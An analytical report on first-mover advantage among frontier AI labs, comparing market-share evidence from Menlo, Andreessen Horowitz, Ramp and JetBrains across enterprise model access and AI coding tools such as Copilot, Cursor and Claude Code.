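# Competition among frontier AI labs and how long an early lead lasts in business and government products

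## What a first-mover advantage is and how AI labs sell to businesses and governments

A first-mover advantage is the extra profit or market share that a company earns because it entered a market before its rivals. Economists and business scholars have argued since the 1980s about how common it is and how long it lasts. The question now matters for frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier labs sell businesses and governments access to their models and to finished products built on them. Rivals tend to match each new product within months, yet investors have valued the leading labs very highly. Those valuations make sense only if customers keep paying profitable prices after a rival starts selling an equally good product, or if the labs gain new customers faster than they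 lose old ones to rivals.

### Where an early lead comes from, and what wears it away

The economist Marvin Lieberman and the marketing scholar David Montgomery set out the standard list of causes in *First Movers Advantages* (1988), a review of existing research. It identifies three things that can favour whoever goes first. The first is technological leadership, which a company can gain through practice, since costs fall as it makes more of something, or by winning a patent or research race. The second is taking scarce assets, such as sites, raw materials or suppliers, before rivals do. For an AI lab, the obvious candidates are computing capacity and experienced researchers. The third is switching costs, meaning everything buyers must spend or risk to move to another seller. A decade later, Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, where a product becomes more useful to each customer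 as more people use it. Lieberman wrote in an encyclopedia entry, *first mover advantage* (2010), that taking scarce assets early "seldom confers a large advantage in practice".

Going first also has disadvantages. Imitators free-ride on the pioneer's research and on the money it spent teaching customers what the product is for. They can wait until someone else has found out which design works and who will pay for it. A technological shift can make the pioneer's skills worthless, as the personal computer did to Digital Equipment Corporation, an early leader in minicomputers. Incumbents are also slow to change, because they have invested in old equipment or because a better product would reduce sales of the one they already have.

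Copying is often cheap and quick. Lieberman and Montgomery's later survey, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), cites Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 percent of the pioneer's cost, and did so within four years in 60 percent of cases. Across 46 major product innovations, the average time before a competitor entered also fell, from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. Since a longer head start generally brings a larger advantage in market share, the few months that an AI product usually gets should bring only a small one.

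Whether entering a market first helps a company depends heavily on how success is measured. Pioneers tend to hold larger market shares, at least for a while, but a seller with no competitors starts with the whole market, so a large share partly reflects having entered first. Profit is a better test, but the results are mixed. A 2003 study by William Boulding and Markus Christen, which Lieberman and Montgomery discuss, found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Samples that leave out failed companies distort the results further. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied the histories of 36 product categories and found that 47 percent of the pioneers had failed. Many of the "pioneers" in other researchers' samples were followers that had outlived the actual pioneers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage,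 Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Lieberman told the magazine that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". Even when they do well, the cause is hard to identify, because the same strengths may lead a company both to enter first and to succeed.

"First" is also ambiguous. A company can be first to develop a technology, first to sell a product, or first to build up demand for it; most researchers use the date of commercial launch. In memory chips, each new generation is almost a separate market with its own first entrant. Samsung led several generations in a row by reinvesting the high profits it made early in each one, before rivals arrived and prices fell. This is probably the most hopeful precedent for an AI lab, which replaces its models several times a year and can enter a category late but still be first with the version customers want. Leading this way is expensive,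 though, because the company has to win again with each generation.

In a 2005 *Harvard Business Review* article, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla tried to explain why some pioneers last and others vanish. They pointed to two speeds, the pace of technical change and the pace at which the market grows, neither of which a single company usually controls. A digest of the argument from Zawya (2005) gives examples:

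- Slow technology, slow market. Hoover began making upright vacuum cleaners in 1908, and by 1930 fewer than five percent of households had bought one. The company had decades to learn the business and win over new groups of customers.
- Slow technology, fast market. Sony built the Walkman from mature parts and still held close to 48 percent of a huge market ten years later, though it needed its brand, designers and marketing money to do so.
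- Fast technology, slow market. Early entrants lose money for years while newcomers arrive with better versions, so even a brief advantage is unlikely. Only a company with very deep pockets gets through.
- Fast technology, fast market. A pioneer is highly vulnerable here. Netscape, which sold the first commercial web browser, did not hold its lead against Microsoft. The pioneer often lacks the capacity to serve so many new customers, and the ones it cannot serve are there for others to take.

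A later test supports the warning about technical change. Jaime Gómez, Lanzolla and Juan Maicas found in 2016 that Europe's pioneers in second-generation mobile telephony lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

Frontier AI looks like a case where both the technology and the market change quickly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many companies' models, and found that usage of an improved model jumped on release and levelled off within a few weeks. According to Suarez and Lanzolla's account, leads in such a market should be short.

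Leapfrogging does the most damage, however, when all buyers rank quality in the same order. A company whose customers have particular tastes can lose the top spot and still keep those customers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Fradkin found that usage of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, with no obvious change in usage of competing models. Anthropic's customers may have valued something that benchmarks missed, or they may have stayed out of habit or because their coding tools worked best with Claude. Usage data alone cannot separate these explanations, which have very different implications for how long the customers will stay.

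### Copying and complementary assets

The economist David Teece studied the related question of who profits from an innovation. His best-known example is EMI, a British music and electronics company that brought the CAT scanner, a machine that makes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, to the United States in 1973. Later entrants took the market. EMI had lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

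Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) set out to explain such cases, and his revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, bases the explanation on three factors. The first is how easily others can copy the innovation, which depends on the law and the nature of the knowledge. The second is whether the industry has settled on a dominant design, because companies compete over what the product should be until then and mostly on price and scale afterwards. The third is what Teece calls complementary assets, the other things a company needs to sell the innovation, such as factories, distribution, after-sales support or related software.

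If a product is hard to copy, the innovator has time to correct a bad first design and to build or buy complementary assets, such as factories and a sales force. If copying is easy, the innovator lacks that time, and once a dominant design appears, the advantage passes to whoever already has those assets. General-purpose assets matter less because the innovator can rent them, but owners of specialised assets have a strong bargaining position. IBM's personal computer of 1981 was an enormous success even though it had no advanced parts or novel architecture.

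Teece (2018) argued in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* that protection against copying is often weak in digital businesses. He classed AI as an "enabling technology", one that improves over time and makes other inventions possible, and said that the pioneers of such technologies can typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create.

Frontier models are hard to copy because a lab can keep its model's parameters secret and few companies can afford to train one. Product ideas are harder to hide, since anyone can watch a program that edits code and see what it does. Staff also change employers, and rivals can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation. The complementary assets in Teece's argument include data centres, office software, code editors, purchasing contracts and security approvals. Microsoft and Amazon own many of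 these. Google does too, and it also trains its own frontier models, which on Teece's reasoning puts it in the best position, whoever launches first.

### Switching costs and multi-homing

If rivals can copy a product, switching costs are the main thing left to keep customers from leaving. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) says these costs arise when a customer makes an investment specific to their current seller and would have to make it again for a new one. Examples include learning a program and doing the paperwork to move a bank account. Airlines create switching costs on purpose with frequent-flyer schemes. A company that switches to another supplier's AI model may have to rewrite its instructions to the model, retest its software, put the new supplier through a security review and retrain its staff.

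Switching costs let a supplier raise its price to some extent without losing customers. Suppose two suppliers offer equally good service for the same monthly fee, and switching costs a customer the equivalent of one month's bill. If the customer looks a year ahead, its current supplier can raise the price by up to a twelfth before switching is worthwhile. If switching were free, any increase would give the customer a reason to leave.

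Sellers know this in advance, so they compete for customers who have not yet chosen a supplier. Klemperer describes a pattern of bargain first and "ripoff" later, in which sellers use introductory offers and price wars to win customers they can charge more afterwards. In the simplest models, the early bargain exactly offsets the later overcharge. Most models predict higher profits for sellers overall, though Klemperer admits there is little convincing evidence from real markets. Heavy discounts in an AI lab's accounts could therefore be an investment in customers who will later pay full price, or a sign that customers will leave for whoever is cheapest, and the two look alike while the discounts last.

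Switching costs also help a market leader less than one might expect. A seller that must charge all customers the same price has to choose between earning more from existing customers and attracting new ones. The company with the most customers sets the higher price, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. Entrants can then undercut it, and large market shares tend to shrink. Entry is even easier in a fast-growing market, where a new company can survive by selling to buyers who have never signed with anyone.

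Multi-homing, which means using several suppliers at once and moving work between them, further weakens a supplier's hold on its customers. A customer that has accounts with two labs, and software that works with both, has already done the work of switching. It can send the next job to whichever lab is cheaper or better, so neither can raise its price much without losing work. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter make multi-homing easier because a developer connects once and can then call hundreds of models.

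It is less clear how much businesses do this. Fradkin found that popular applications used a mix of models, but an application has many users, and each of them might stick to one model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used records of individual firms from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The share of firms using more than one model had grown steadily, but most of those firms gave nearly all their work to a single model, and the economists interpreted the rest as experimentation. The records came mostly from customers choosing among OpenAI's own models, so they provide little evidence about moves between labs. Even an unused second account has some value, because it makes a threat to leave believable when the contract comes up for renewal.

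### What the labs sell and how they charge

The simplest product is access to a model through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send work to a lab's model and get the result back. The customer can build whatever it likes with the model and pays for what it uses. Some customers are wholesale buyers, which buy access in bulk and resell it inside their own products, typically a code editor with an AI assistant. Such a company can be both a lab's largest customer and its competitor.

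Coding agents are programs that use a model to read, change, run and test code with little human help. A harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. The labs sell their own agents, and other companies sell harnesses that accept models from several labs, so a programmer may be able to change either the model or the harness and keep the other. Work assistants help office staff by drafting documents, searching company files and carrying out tasks in other software. The more files and systems a customer connects to its assistant, the more it has to rebuild if it switches to another one.

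Labs sell governments the same sorts of product under stricter conditions. Agencies usually require the supplier to run the model in an environment that meets government security rules, and classified work needs separate networks. Approval takes time and effort, so it is a scarce asset in Lieberman and Montgomery's sense, and it gives a supplier an advantage only until rivals are approved too.

Labs charge in two main ways. API customers pay per token, which is a word or part of a word. Demirer and colleagues describe separate charges for the text a customer sends, the text the model writes, the model's intermediate reasoning, and repeated text that the supplier has stored and can process cheaply. Written output costs more than input because the model has to produce it one token at a time. The other method is to charge per seat, which means a fixed monthly or annual fee for each named employee,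 however much that person uses the product. Many coding and office products combine the two, with a seat fee that covers a certain amount of use and a charge for anything above it.

Whether a lab charges by seat or by token determines who bears the risk of heavy use. Under a seat fee, a few very heavy users can cost the lab more than they pay. Under token charges, the customer bears that risk, but it can cut its bill the same day by sending work elsewhere. A company that has bought a year of seats and adds a rival's product halfway through will pay for both until the year ends.

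List prices can be a misleading measure of competition. Demirer and colleagues found that closed models, whose owners keep the parameters private, mostly stayed at their launch price, and that their successors often cost about the same. Competition gave customers better models for the same money. A lab can therefore leave its list prices unchanged for years while the price of any given level of capability falls sharply. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper by economists at the Toulouse School of Economics, interprets flat per-unit pricing as a sign that labs are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. Such pricing fits Klemperer's bargain phase, but it would also fit a market where no lab has the power to charge more.

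Labs sell much of their model access through the large cloud companies, which rent out computing power and already have contracts with most big organisations. In December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic sold its Claude models directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's models were available from OpenAI and Microsoft, and only Google sold Gemini. Each model usually cost the same wherever the customer bought it. Selling through a cloud company helps a lab get through a customer's purchasing process quickly, but the cloud company also offers rival models and holds the contract with the customer.

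### Why different measures put different companies ahead

Spend share is a supplier's share of the money customers pay, and usage share is its share of the work they run, normally measured in tokens. The two can easily differ. For example, a lab that processes four times as many tokens as its rival at a tenth of the price per token has a much larger usage share but only 40% of the rival's revenue. Usage also depends on the kind of work. A coding agent that rereads a large program at every step processes far more text than a model answering a person's request for a summary.

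Spending data have a different weakness because they show whom a firm paid, which may not be the lab whose model it uses. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) draws on data from Ramp, an American company that handles business customers' card payments and invoices. If a firm bought Claude through Amazon, the payee is Amazon, and if it bought a code editor that runs on OpenAI's models, the payee is the editor's maker. A lab that sells mostly through other companies will therefore look smaller than it is. OpenRouter's figures partly avoid this problem because they name the model, but they miss everyone who buys directly from a lab. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies building applications, and Demirer and colleagues warn against treating market shares calculated from its data as shares of the whole market.

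User counts favour products that have a free version or are widely given away. Companies can count registered accounts, people active in the past week or paid seats, and they tend to publish whichever number is largest. Microsoft or Google can add an assistant to software that millions of people already have and report a very large number of users before many of them have tried it.

Adoption surveys usually measure whether a firm uses a product at all, so a five-person shop that tried it once may count the same as a bank that depends on it. A firm with three suppliers counts towards all three totals. In the US Census Bureau survey that *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses, weighting firms by number of employees nearly doubles the rate of AI use, because large firms are much more likely to use it. It also matters who runs a survey. Two of the best-known surveys of business buyers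 come from the venture capital firms Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI.

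## OpenAI's early lead in selling model access to businesses

OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model through an API in 2020. Anthropic did not start selling its Claude models until 2023, so OpenAI had almost three years with little serious competition. OpenAI still received about half of what businesses spent on model access in 2023, but Anthropic had overtaken it by mid-2025.

These estimates come from Menlo Ventures, the Anthropic investor, whose reports cover the whole period:

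| Share of enterprise API spending | 2023 | Mid-2025 | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | – | 21% | 9% |

OpenAI's share halved and then recovered slightly, while Anthropic's kept rising. Since late 2025, both have taken share from Google and smaller suppliers.

### How Menlo arrives at its shares

The late-2025 figures in *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) are based on a November survey of 495 American executives and technical leaders at companies that already had AI tools. Respondents said what proportion of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's AI applications, counting startups as well as large enterprises, and checked the totals against published financial figures where it could. Because this method estimates spending mainly from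 usage, it can understate spending on labs that charge more per token.

Menlo Ventures' next report, *2026* (2026), is not fully comparable with the earlier one. It puts total enterprise spending for 2025 at $33 billion, rather than $37 billion. Menlo probably excluded the infrastructure used to train models, which made up $4 billion of the earlier total, because the new total covers only "deployment" spending. The new report also revises the 2024 figure from $11.5 billion to $8.5 billion.

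Menlo may also have changed what its market shares measure. Tully and colleagues put open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, at 11% of the market in 2025. The 2026 report describes that 11% as a share of usage and puts the same models at only 4% of spending. If Menlo now tracks spending more strictly, the new method favours whichever lab charges most per token. That could explain some of the shift from Google to Anthropic, though probably not all of the 15-point gain.

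Menlo also has a financial stake in Anthropic, and used its website to congratulate the company on its stock-market flotation "from your partners at Menlo Ventures". Payment data from companies with no such stake also show Anthropic gaining, though by different amounts and on different dates.

### The releases that moved customers

Tully and colleagues trace the change to June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and demand for AI coding tools began to grow rapidly. Enterprise spending on those tools rose from $550 million to $4 billion in 2025. Anthropic's share of API spending had already doubled from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024. Many programmers could easily switch to the new model without changing their tools because Cursor, a code editor that works with several labs' models, offered it as soon as it came out.

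Anthropic then improved its models often enough to stay ahead in coding. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Fradkin found that on OpenRouter the new model mostly took usage from Anthropic's previous one. Menlo put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 42% in mid-2025 and 54% at the end of the year, against 21% for OpenAI, and credited much of this to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

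Google came close to taking the lead in coding from Anthropic. Its Gemini 3 Pro, released in mid-November 2025, led on most major benchmarks but trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. A week later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and widened its lead in coding. Google's share of API spending then fell by more than half, according to Menlo's figures. Leading most benchmarks apparently did little for Google's sales while it trailed in coding, the work customers spent most on.

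Opus 4.5 also made agents more useful, and agents use far more tokens than people asking questions. According to Menlo's 2026 report, agent traffic on OpenRouter, another Menlo investment, tripled in the week after Opus 4.5 launched. It overtook human traffic in early February 2026, after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and now makes up 80% of tokens there.

Growth in spending on coding can change labs' market shares even if no customer switches. Suppose a lab has 54% of spending on coding and 30% of everything else. If coding is a third of the market, the lab's overall share is 38%. If coding grows to two thirds of the market, the lab's share rises to 46%. Some of OpenAI's decline probably happened this way, because its early customers used models for chatbots and document search while the fastest growth was in coding.

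First-time buyers show preferences more clearly than existing customers because they have no old supplier to leave. Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026) used data on these businesses from Ramp, a payments company. In early December 2025, OpenAI received 60% of their combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. The split was even about a month later, and by mid-March Anthropic's share was over 73%. The timing fits the release of Opus 4.5, but other causes, such as Anthropic's marketing or growing reputation, could also explain the shift.

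Independent developers seem to have moved to Anthropic much earlier. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that OpenRouter's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the week of 7 September 2026, for the first time since February 2024. Anthropic's lead on OpenRouter therefore began before it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that release cannot fully explain the shift. OpenAI's return to first place there also shows that Anthropic's lead is vulnerable. In the same month, a chart from Ramp showed spending on OpenAI's Astra model passing spending on Anthropic's Fable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) describes business uptake of Fable 5 as "mediocre".

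### Large companies stayed with OpenAI for longer

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives by Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor. Their companies were all in the Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies, and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. OpenAI received about 56% of the companies' spending on models, and 78% of them used its models in live systems, compared with 44% for Anthropic's. Anthropic had gained the most since May 2025. The sample was not random, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that it might over-represent companies more advanced in using AI.

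Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI led in general chatbots, internal knowledge search and customer support, which were among the first uses large companies made of AI. Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers used one of its two newest models, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, while 46% of OpenAI's had moved to GPT-5.2. Many others kept older OpenAI models because these still "work well enough". Being first therefore gives OpenAI a real but modest advantage, since it helps the company keep existing work but does little to win new work. 81% of the companies were already using or testing models from at least three families.

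### Ramp's count of paying businesses

Ramp publishes a monthly index of how many American businesses on its platform pay each lab for subscriptions or tokens. OpenAI led by more than 20 points in October 2025 (*AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*) and by 16 points in January 2026 (*Anthropic's breakout month*). By April, Anthropic was ahead (*Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*).

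In the latest figures, for October 2026, Ramp's lead economist put Anthropic at 44.8% of businesses and OpenAI at 40.6% (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026). OpenAI had narrowed the gap to 3.2 points in September, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), but it widened to 4.2 points in October.

| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI | Pay any AI supplier | Must pay both, at least |
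|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | 44.8% | 5.3% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 46.8% | 8.6% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | 50.6% | 16.1% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | 56.8% | 28.6% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In October 2026 the two labs' percentages add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of businesses, or at least half of those buying AI, must have paid both labs. Many of Anthropic's new customers on Ramp must therefore have kept OpenAI or signed up with both labs, so they can move work between the two.

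Anthropic may have overtaken OpenAI in May rather than April. AI Directory, covering Ramp's next monthly release, reported that Anthropic rose 2.5 points to 41% in May, which implies 38.5% for April, well above the 34.4% Ramp first published. OpenAI was roughly flat at 39.5%, so it would still have led in April. Ramp seems to have recalculated earlier months with a larger sample, since its index covered more than 50,000 businesses when VentureBeat (2026) reported the April figures and more than 70,000 a month later. OpenAI's apparent jump from 32.3% in April to 40.6% in October is therefore mostly due to the change in data.

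The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) concluded from the April figures that Anthropic "now sells more B2B AI than OpenAI", but those figures count customers and don't show who sells more. Anthropic's lead is larger in Ramp's separate spending data. According to SaaStr, Anthropic received 60.5% of what businesses on Ramp spent on tokens in the week ending 23 October 2026.

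Ramp's customers are disproportionately startups and technology companies. The index also misses much of what large companies buy, since those companies often use other payment providers or buy through a cloud company. This undercounts Google the most. When an earlier edition of the index put Google at about 1%, SaaStr wrote that the figure "severely understates actual usage".

### VentureBeat's survey of agent platforms

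In August 2026 the technology publication VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly used to coordinate their AI agents. Such a platform decides which agents run, what each is allowed to access and what happens when a step fails. Marshall reports that of the 162 companies that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Among companies with OpenAI's agent tools, 69% made them their primary platform, compared with 38% for Anthropic's.

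If these choices last, they matter more than a month's spending, because a company that builds its agents on one lab's platform has to rebuild them to leave. But the survey gives little reason to think that they last or that it measures them reliably. Microsoft's platform led in April and May, Anthropic's in June, Microsoft's again in July and OpenAI's in August. Companies do not replace such systems every month, so most of the changes in the lead must come from changes in who answered. Respondents chose to take part, and the August group leaned towards mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. Marshall describes the results as a snapshot rather than a trend.

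### Why the rankings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two firms treated coding startups, which buy model access wholesale and use huge numbers of tokens. Menlo included startups and gave the largest ones the most weight, while Andreessen Horowitz left coding startups out. Both choices are defensible, but each favours the lab in which the firm has invested, so the results could differ this way even if neither firm distorted any answers.

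Spending is also concentrated. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses on Ramp provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn there. In October the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median business spent $16.32. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A lab can therefore be the usual choice at most companies and still earn far less than a rival that the heaviest users prefer.

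The dates also matter, because Andreessen Horowitz published its survey in January 2026, before most of Anthropic's gains among Ramp's customers. Wang and colleagues' respondents expected spending to keep shifting away from OpenAI. VentureBeat asked about the software that coordinates agents, so a company running Claude models on Microsoft's or Google's platform could name Microsoft or Google as its primary choice.

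The evidence suggests that Anthropic leads in total spending on model access, and that OpenAI led among very large companies until at least early 2026. Independent developers switched first and large companies last. Switching costs could explain this order, because large companies buy more slowly and have more systems to retest. Large companies outside the technology industry also do less coding, which could explain it too. The surveys cannot separate these explanations, but only switching costs would protect OpenAI once those companies start using coding agents heavily.

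### Rival estimates of the market's size

Estimates of the whole market vary far more than the shares do. For 2025, Menlo's original figure was $37 billion, the research firm IDC had $307 billion and its competitor Gartner forecast $1.478 trillion. Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, argues that all of them are right about different things:

- Gartner counts the full retail price of any product with an AI feature. A $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200.
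- IDC leaves out consumer devices but includes hardware and services sold as part of business AI systems, along with resellers' margins.
- Dubach's own sum of what 68 suppliers say they earn comes to about $123 billion worldwide. Only about $63 billion of that has support from company filings or from dollar figures that executives have given publicly.
- Menlo counts only American businesses and only generative AI.

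Dubach subtracts one category after another to get from Gartner's total to Menlo's, but the steps are rough. The deductions he lists between Gartner and IDC add up to about $80 billion less than the gap between their totals, and he admits that his final figure is close to Menlo's partly by coincidence. Many of the suppliers' figures are also run-rate revenue from as late as May 2026, meaning revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, while Menlo's figure is for 2025. A few months make a large difference because the market is growing several times over each year.

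When Microsoft sells access to an OpenAI model, both companies may report revenue from the same customer payment, so adding the labs' revenue to the cloud companies' without correcting for the overlap overstates the market. Dubach subtracts $11 billion for the overlap between OpenAI and Microsoft and $7 billion for Anthropic's sales through Amazon and Google, though the $7 billion is his own assumption.

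Menlo's newest total, $177 billion by September 2026, appears to be September's pace projected over a full year, since Menlo describes the increase over 2025 as new annual spending. If the $33 billion for 2025 is actual spending that year, the reported 5.4-fold growth is too high because it is based on two different measures.

### Lost share and growing sales

OpenAI's API sales to businesses grew even as it lost its lead. Tully and colleagues estimated that businesses spent $12.5 billion on model APIs in 2025, so OpenAI's 27% share was worth about $3.4 billion. In 2023 its share was 50%, but businesses spent only $1.7 billion on all generative AI, so its API sales to them were at most $850 million. On Menlo's numbers, OpenAI's sales at least roughly quadrupled while its share almost halved. Wang and colleagues likewise found strong growth in spending on all three labs. Google's share fell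 from 21% to 9%, but its sales would have fallen only if total API spending had grown less than 2.3-fold.

Losing first place still cost OpenAI a lot of revenue. If it had kept half the market in 2025, it would have earned about $6.3 billion from these customers, nearly $3 billion more than it did. An investor who assumed in 2023 that OpenAI would keep its share would have been right to expect sales to grow quickly, but most of those sales went to other companies.

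When the market was growing fast, a lab could lose share and still increase its sales, but growth has since slowed. Kharazian found that total AI spending by businesses on Ramp rose only 1.65% in October 2026, while the average price per token fell 21% in a month. Spending on tokens rose 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. At that rate of market growth, a lab whose share slips from 40% to 39% in a month sells less than it did the month before.

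## GitHub Copilot and Cursor

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Cursor, from the startup Anysphere, led the market for AI coding tools before the frontier labs sold much of their own. Copilot came first, and Cursor became its strongest early challenger. Both depended on models that other companies had trained, and both lost ground after one of those companies, Anthropic, started selling a coding agent directly to programmers.

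### Copilot's head start

GitHub, the website where most programmers store and share code, opened a preview of Copilot in June 2021. The tool suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, using an OpenAI model called Codex (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent). GitHub began selling Copilot to the public a year later for $10 a month, before ChatGPT existed and nine months before Anthropic first sold a model.

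Microsoft also had nearly everything else such a product needed. It had bought GitHub in 2018 and first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It made Visual Studio Code, the most widely used code editor, and its sales staff already had contracts with most large companies. Teece calls assets like these complementary, and his argument implies that their owner should do well even when others copy the product.

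The editor turned out to be a weak asset. Microsoft had published most of the editor's source code for anyone to reuse, and Anysphere built Cursor from it. Programmers who moved to Cursor had very little to relearn because they kept the same layout and keyboard shortcuts, and most of their add-ons.

Copilot also ran only on OpenAI's models until October 2024, when GitHub announced that it would add Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cursor's users had been using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about four months by then. Offering rivals' models helped Microsoft keep customers who preferred Claude, but it also left Copilot without a model of its own to set it apart.

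### The JetBrains surveys

The best public record of what happened next comes from JetBrains, which makes code editors. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide between May and July 2026. An earlier JetBrains post, *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* (2026), has figures for January 2026 and some for 2025.

| Share of developers using the tool at work | Mid-2025 | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
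|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 29% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3% | 18% | 39% |
| Cursor | – | 18% | 12% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | – | 3% | 16% |

Copilot's share of developers did not fall between mid-2025 and January 2026, while Claude Code's rose from 3% to 18%. Most of Claude Code's first users must therefore have been adding it to tools they already used or using such a tool for the first time. Copilot's share fell only after January, by more than a quarter. This fits a report by the technology news site The Information that companies moved to Claude Code "en masse" between the end of 2025 and early 2026, often from Copilot or Cursor.

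Being well known did not help Copilot much. In the summer survey, 79% of developers had heard of it, including 86% to 90% in Europe, the UK and the US. Distribution seems to have helped more. In January, 40% of developers at companies with over 5,000 employees used Copilot, against 29% overall. Employers of that size usually choose the tool and often already have a Microsoft contract. JetBrains concluded in April that "product excellence now outweighs ecosystem lock-in", which was premature because Copilot was still the most used tool in its own data. The summer figures support the claim better, although they don't show whether the largest companies have also moved away from Copilot.

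The January numbers come from a different JetBrains survey, which recruited developers mainly through Instagram advertisements, so a change of a few points between January and the summer could come from the difference between the surveys. Claude Code's doubling is too large to explain that way. JetBrains also has several commercial interests in this market, because it sells its own AI tools and builds Claude, Codex and Copilot into its editors.

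The survey counts the developers who use each product. The figures for the seven products that JetBrains lists add up to 110%, so many developers must use more than one. Still, about four fifths of those who used Claude Code at work, or 31% of all developers, said it was the tool they used most.

Copilot's position looks even weaker when measured by spending. Menlo Ventures estimates that young AI companies now take 96% of business spending on coding applications. Established software firms share the other 4%, about $1.4 billion a year, and Microsoft presumably earns the most of them. Copilot could earn this little despite being used by a fifth of developers if it mostly sells cheap monthly seats while its competitors charge for agents that run for hours.

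### Cursor's growth and its largest bill

Cursor launched in 2023, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX acquires AI unicorn Cursor in $60 billion deal*. By November 2025 its developer, Anysphere, said that annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, and investors valued the company at $29.3 billion.

Much of that business ran on Claude, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that companies like Cursor buy tokens wholesale from the labs and earn the difference between what they pay and what programmers pay them. Under a fixed monthly fee, that margin shrank as a customer used Cursor more. In June 2025 Cursor replaced the fixed number of requests in its $20 plan with $20 worth of model use at the suppliers' own prices. Customers ran out much sooner than they expected, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds.

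By then Cursor was paying a large part of its revenue to Anthropic, its main supplier, which had also become a competitor. Anthropic had released Claude Code in February 2025. It did much of what Cursor's agent did, but ran from a command line or inside the editor a programmer already used.

It is harder to say how much of Cursor's later decline was due to Claude Code. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Cursor fell from 18% in January 2026 to 12% by the summer. The biggest drop was in China, from 28% to 16%. Anthropic does not sell Claude Code there, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

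### Why a supplier competes with its own customers

A lab can find out which products sell without looking at its customers' data. Its invoices show which customers are growing fastest, and its staff can buy their products and see how they work. When the lab enters the market, it has lower costs than the customer because it does not pay its own API prices.

Suppose a company like Cursor charges a programmer $100 a month and pays a lab $80 for tokens. Parekh writes that Anthropic has told partners it earns a gross margin of around 75% on existing models, so say the tokens cost the lab $20 to produce. The lab could sell the same service for $70 and make $50, while the company buying its tokens would lose $10 on every programmer at that price.

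It is less obvious that the lab would want to. It was already making $60 from this programmer through the wholesale buyer, so selling directly at $70 would leave it worse off. Selling directly at $90 would make it $70 and still undercut the buyer. A deeper cut makes sense only if the lab expects to lose the wholesale business anyway. It has good reason to worry about that, because a coding tool that works with several labs' models can quickly switch to another lab's model, and its users may hardly notice. This risk gives the lab a reason to sell directly to those users, which in turn gives the buyer even more reason to switch.

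A buyer's quickest response to a supplier that competes with it is to switch to another. Parekh calls wholesale buyers the most price-sensitive customers in AI and the fastest to switch. Replit, another coding company, needed only hours of code changes to switch. But the other large labs also sell coding agents, so the buyer may only be replacing one competitor with another.

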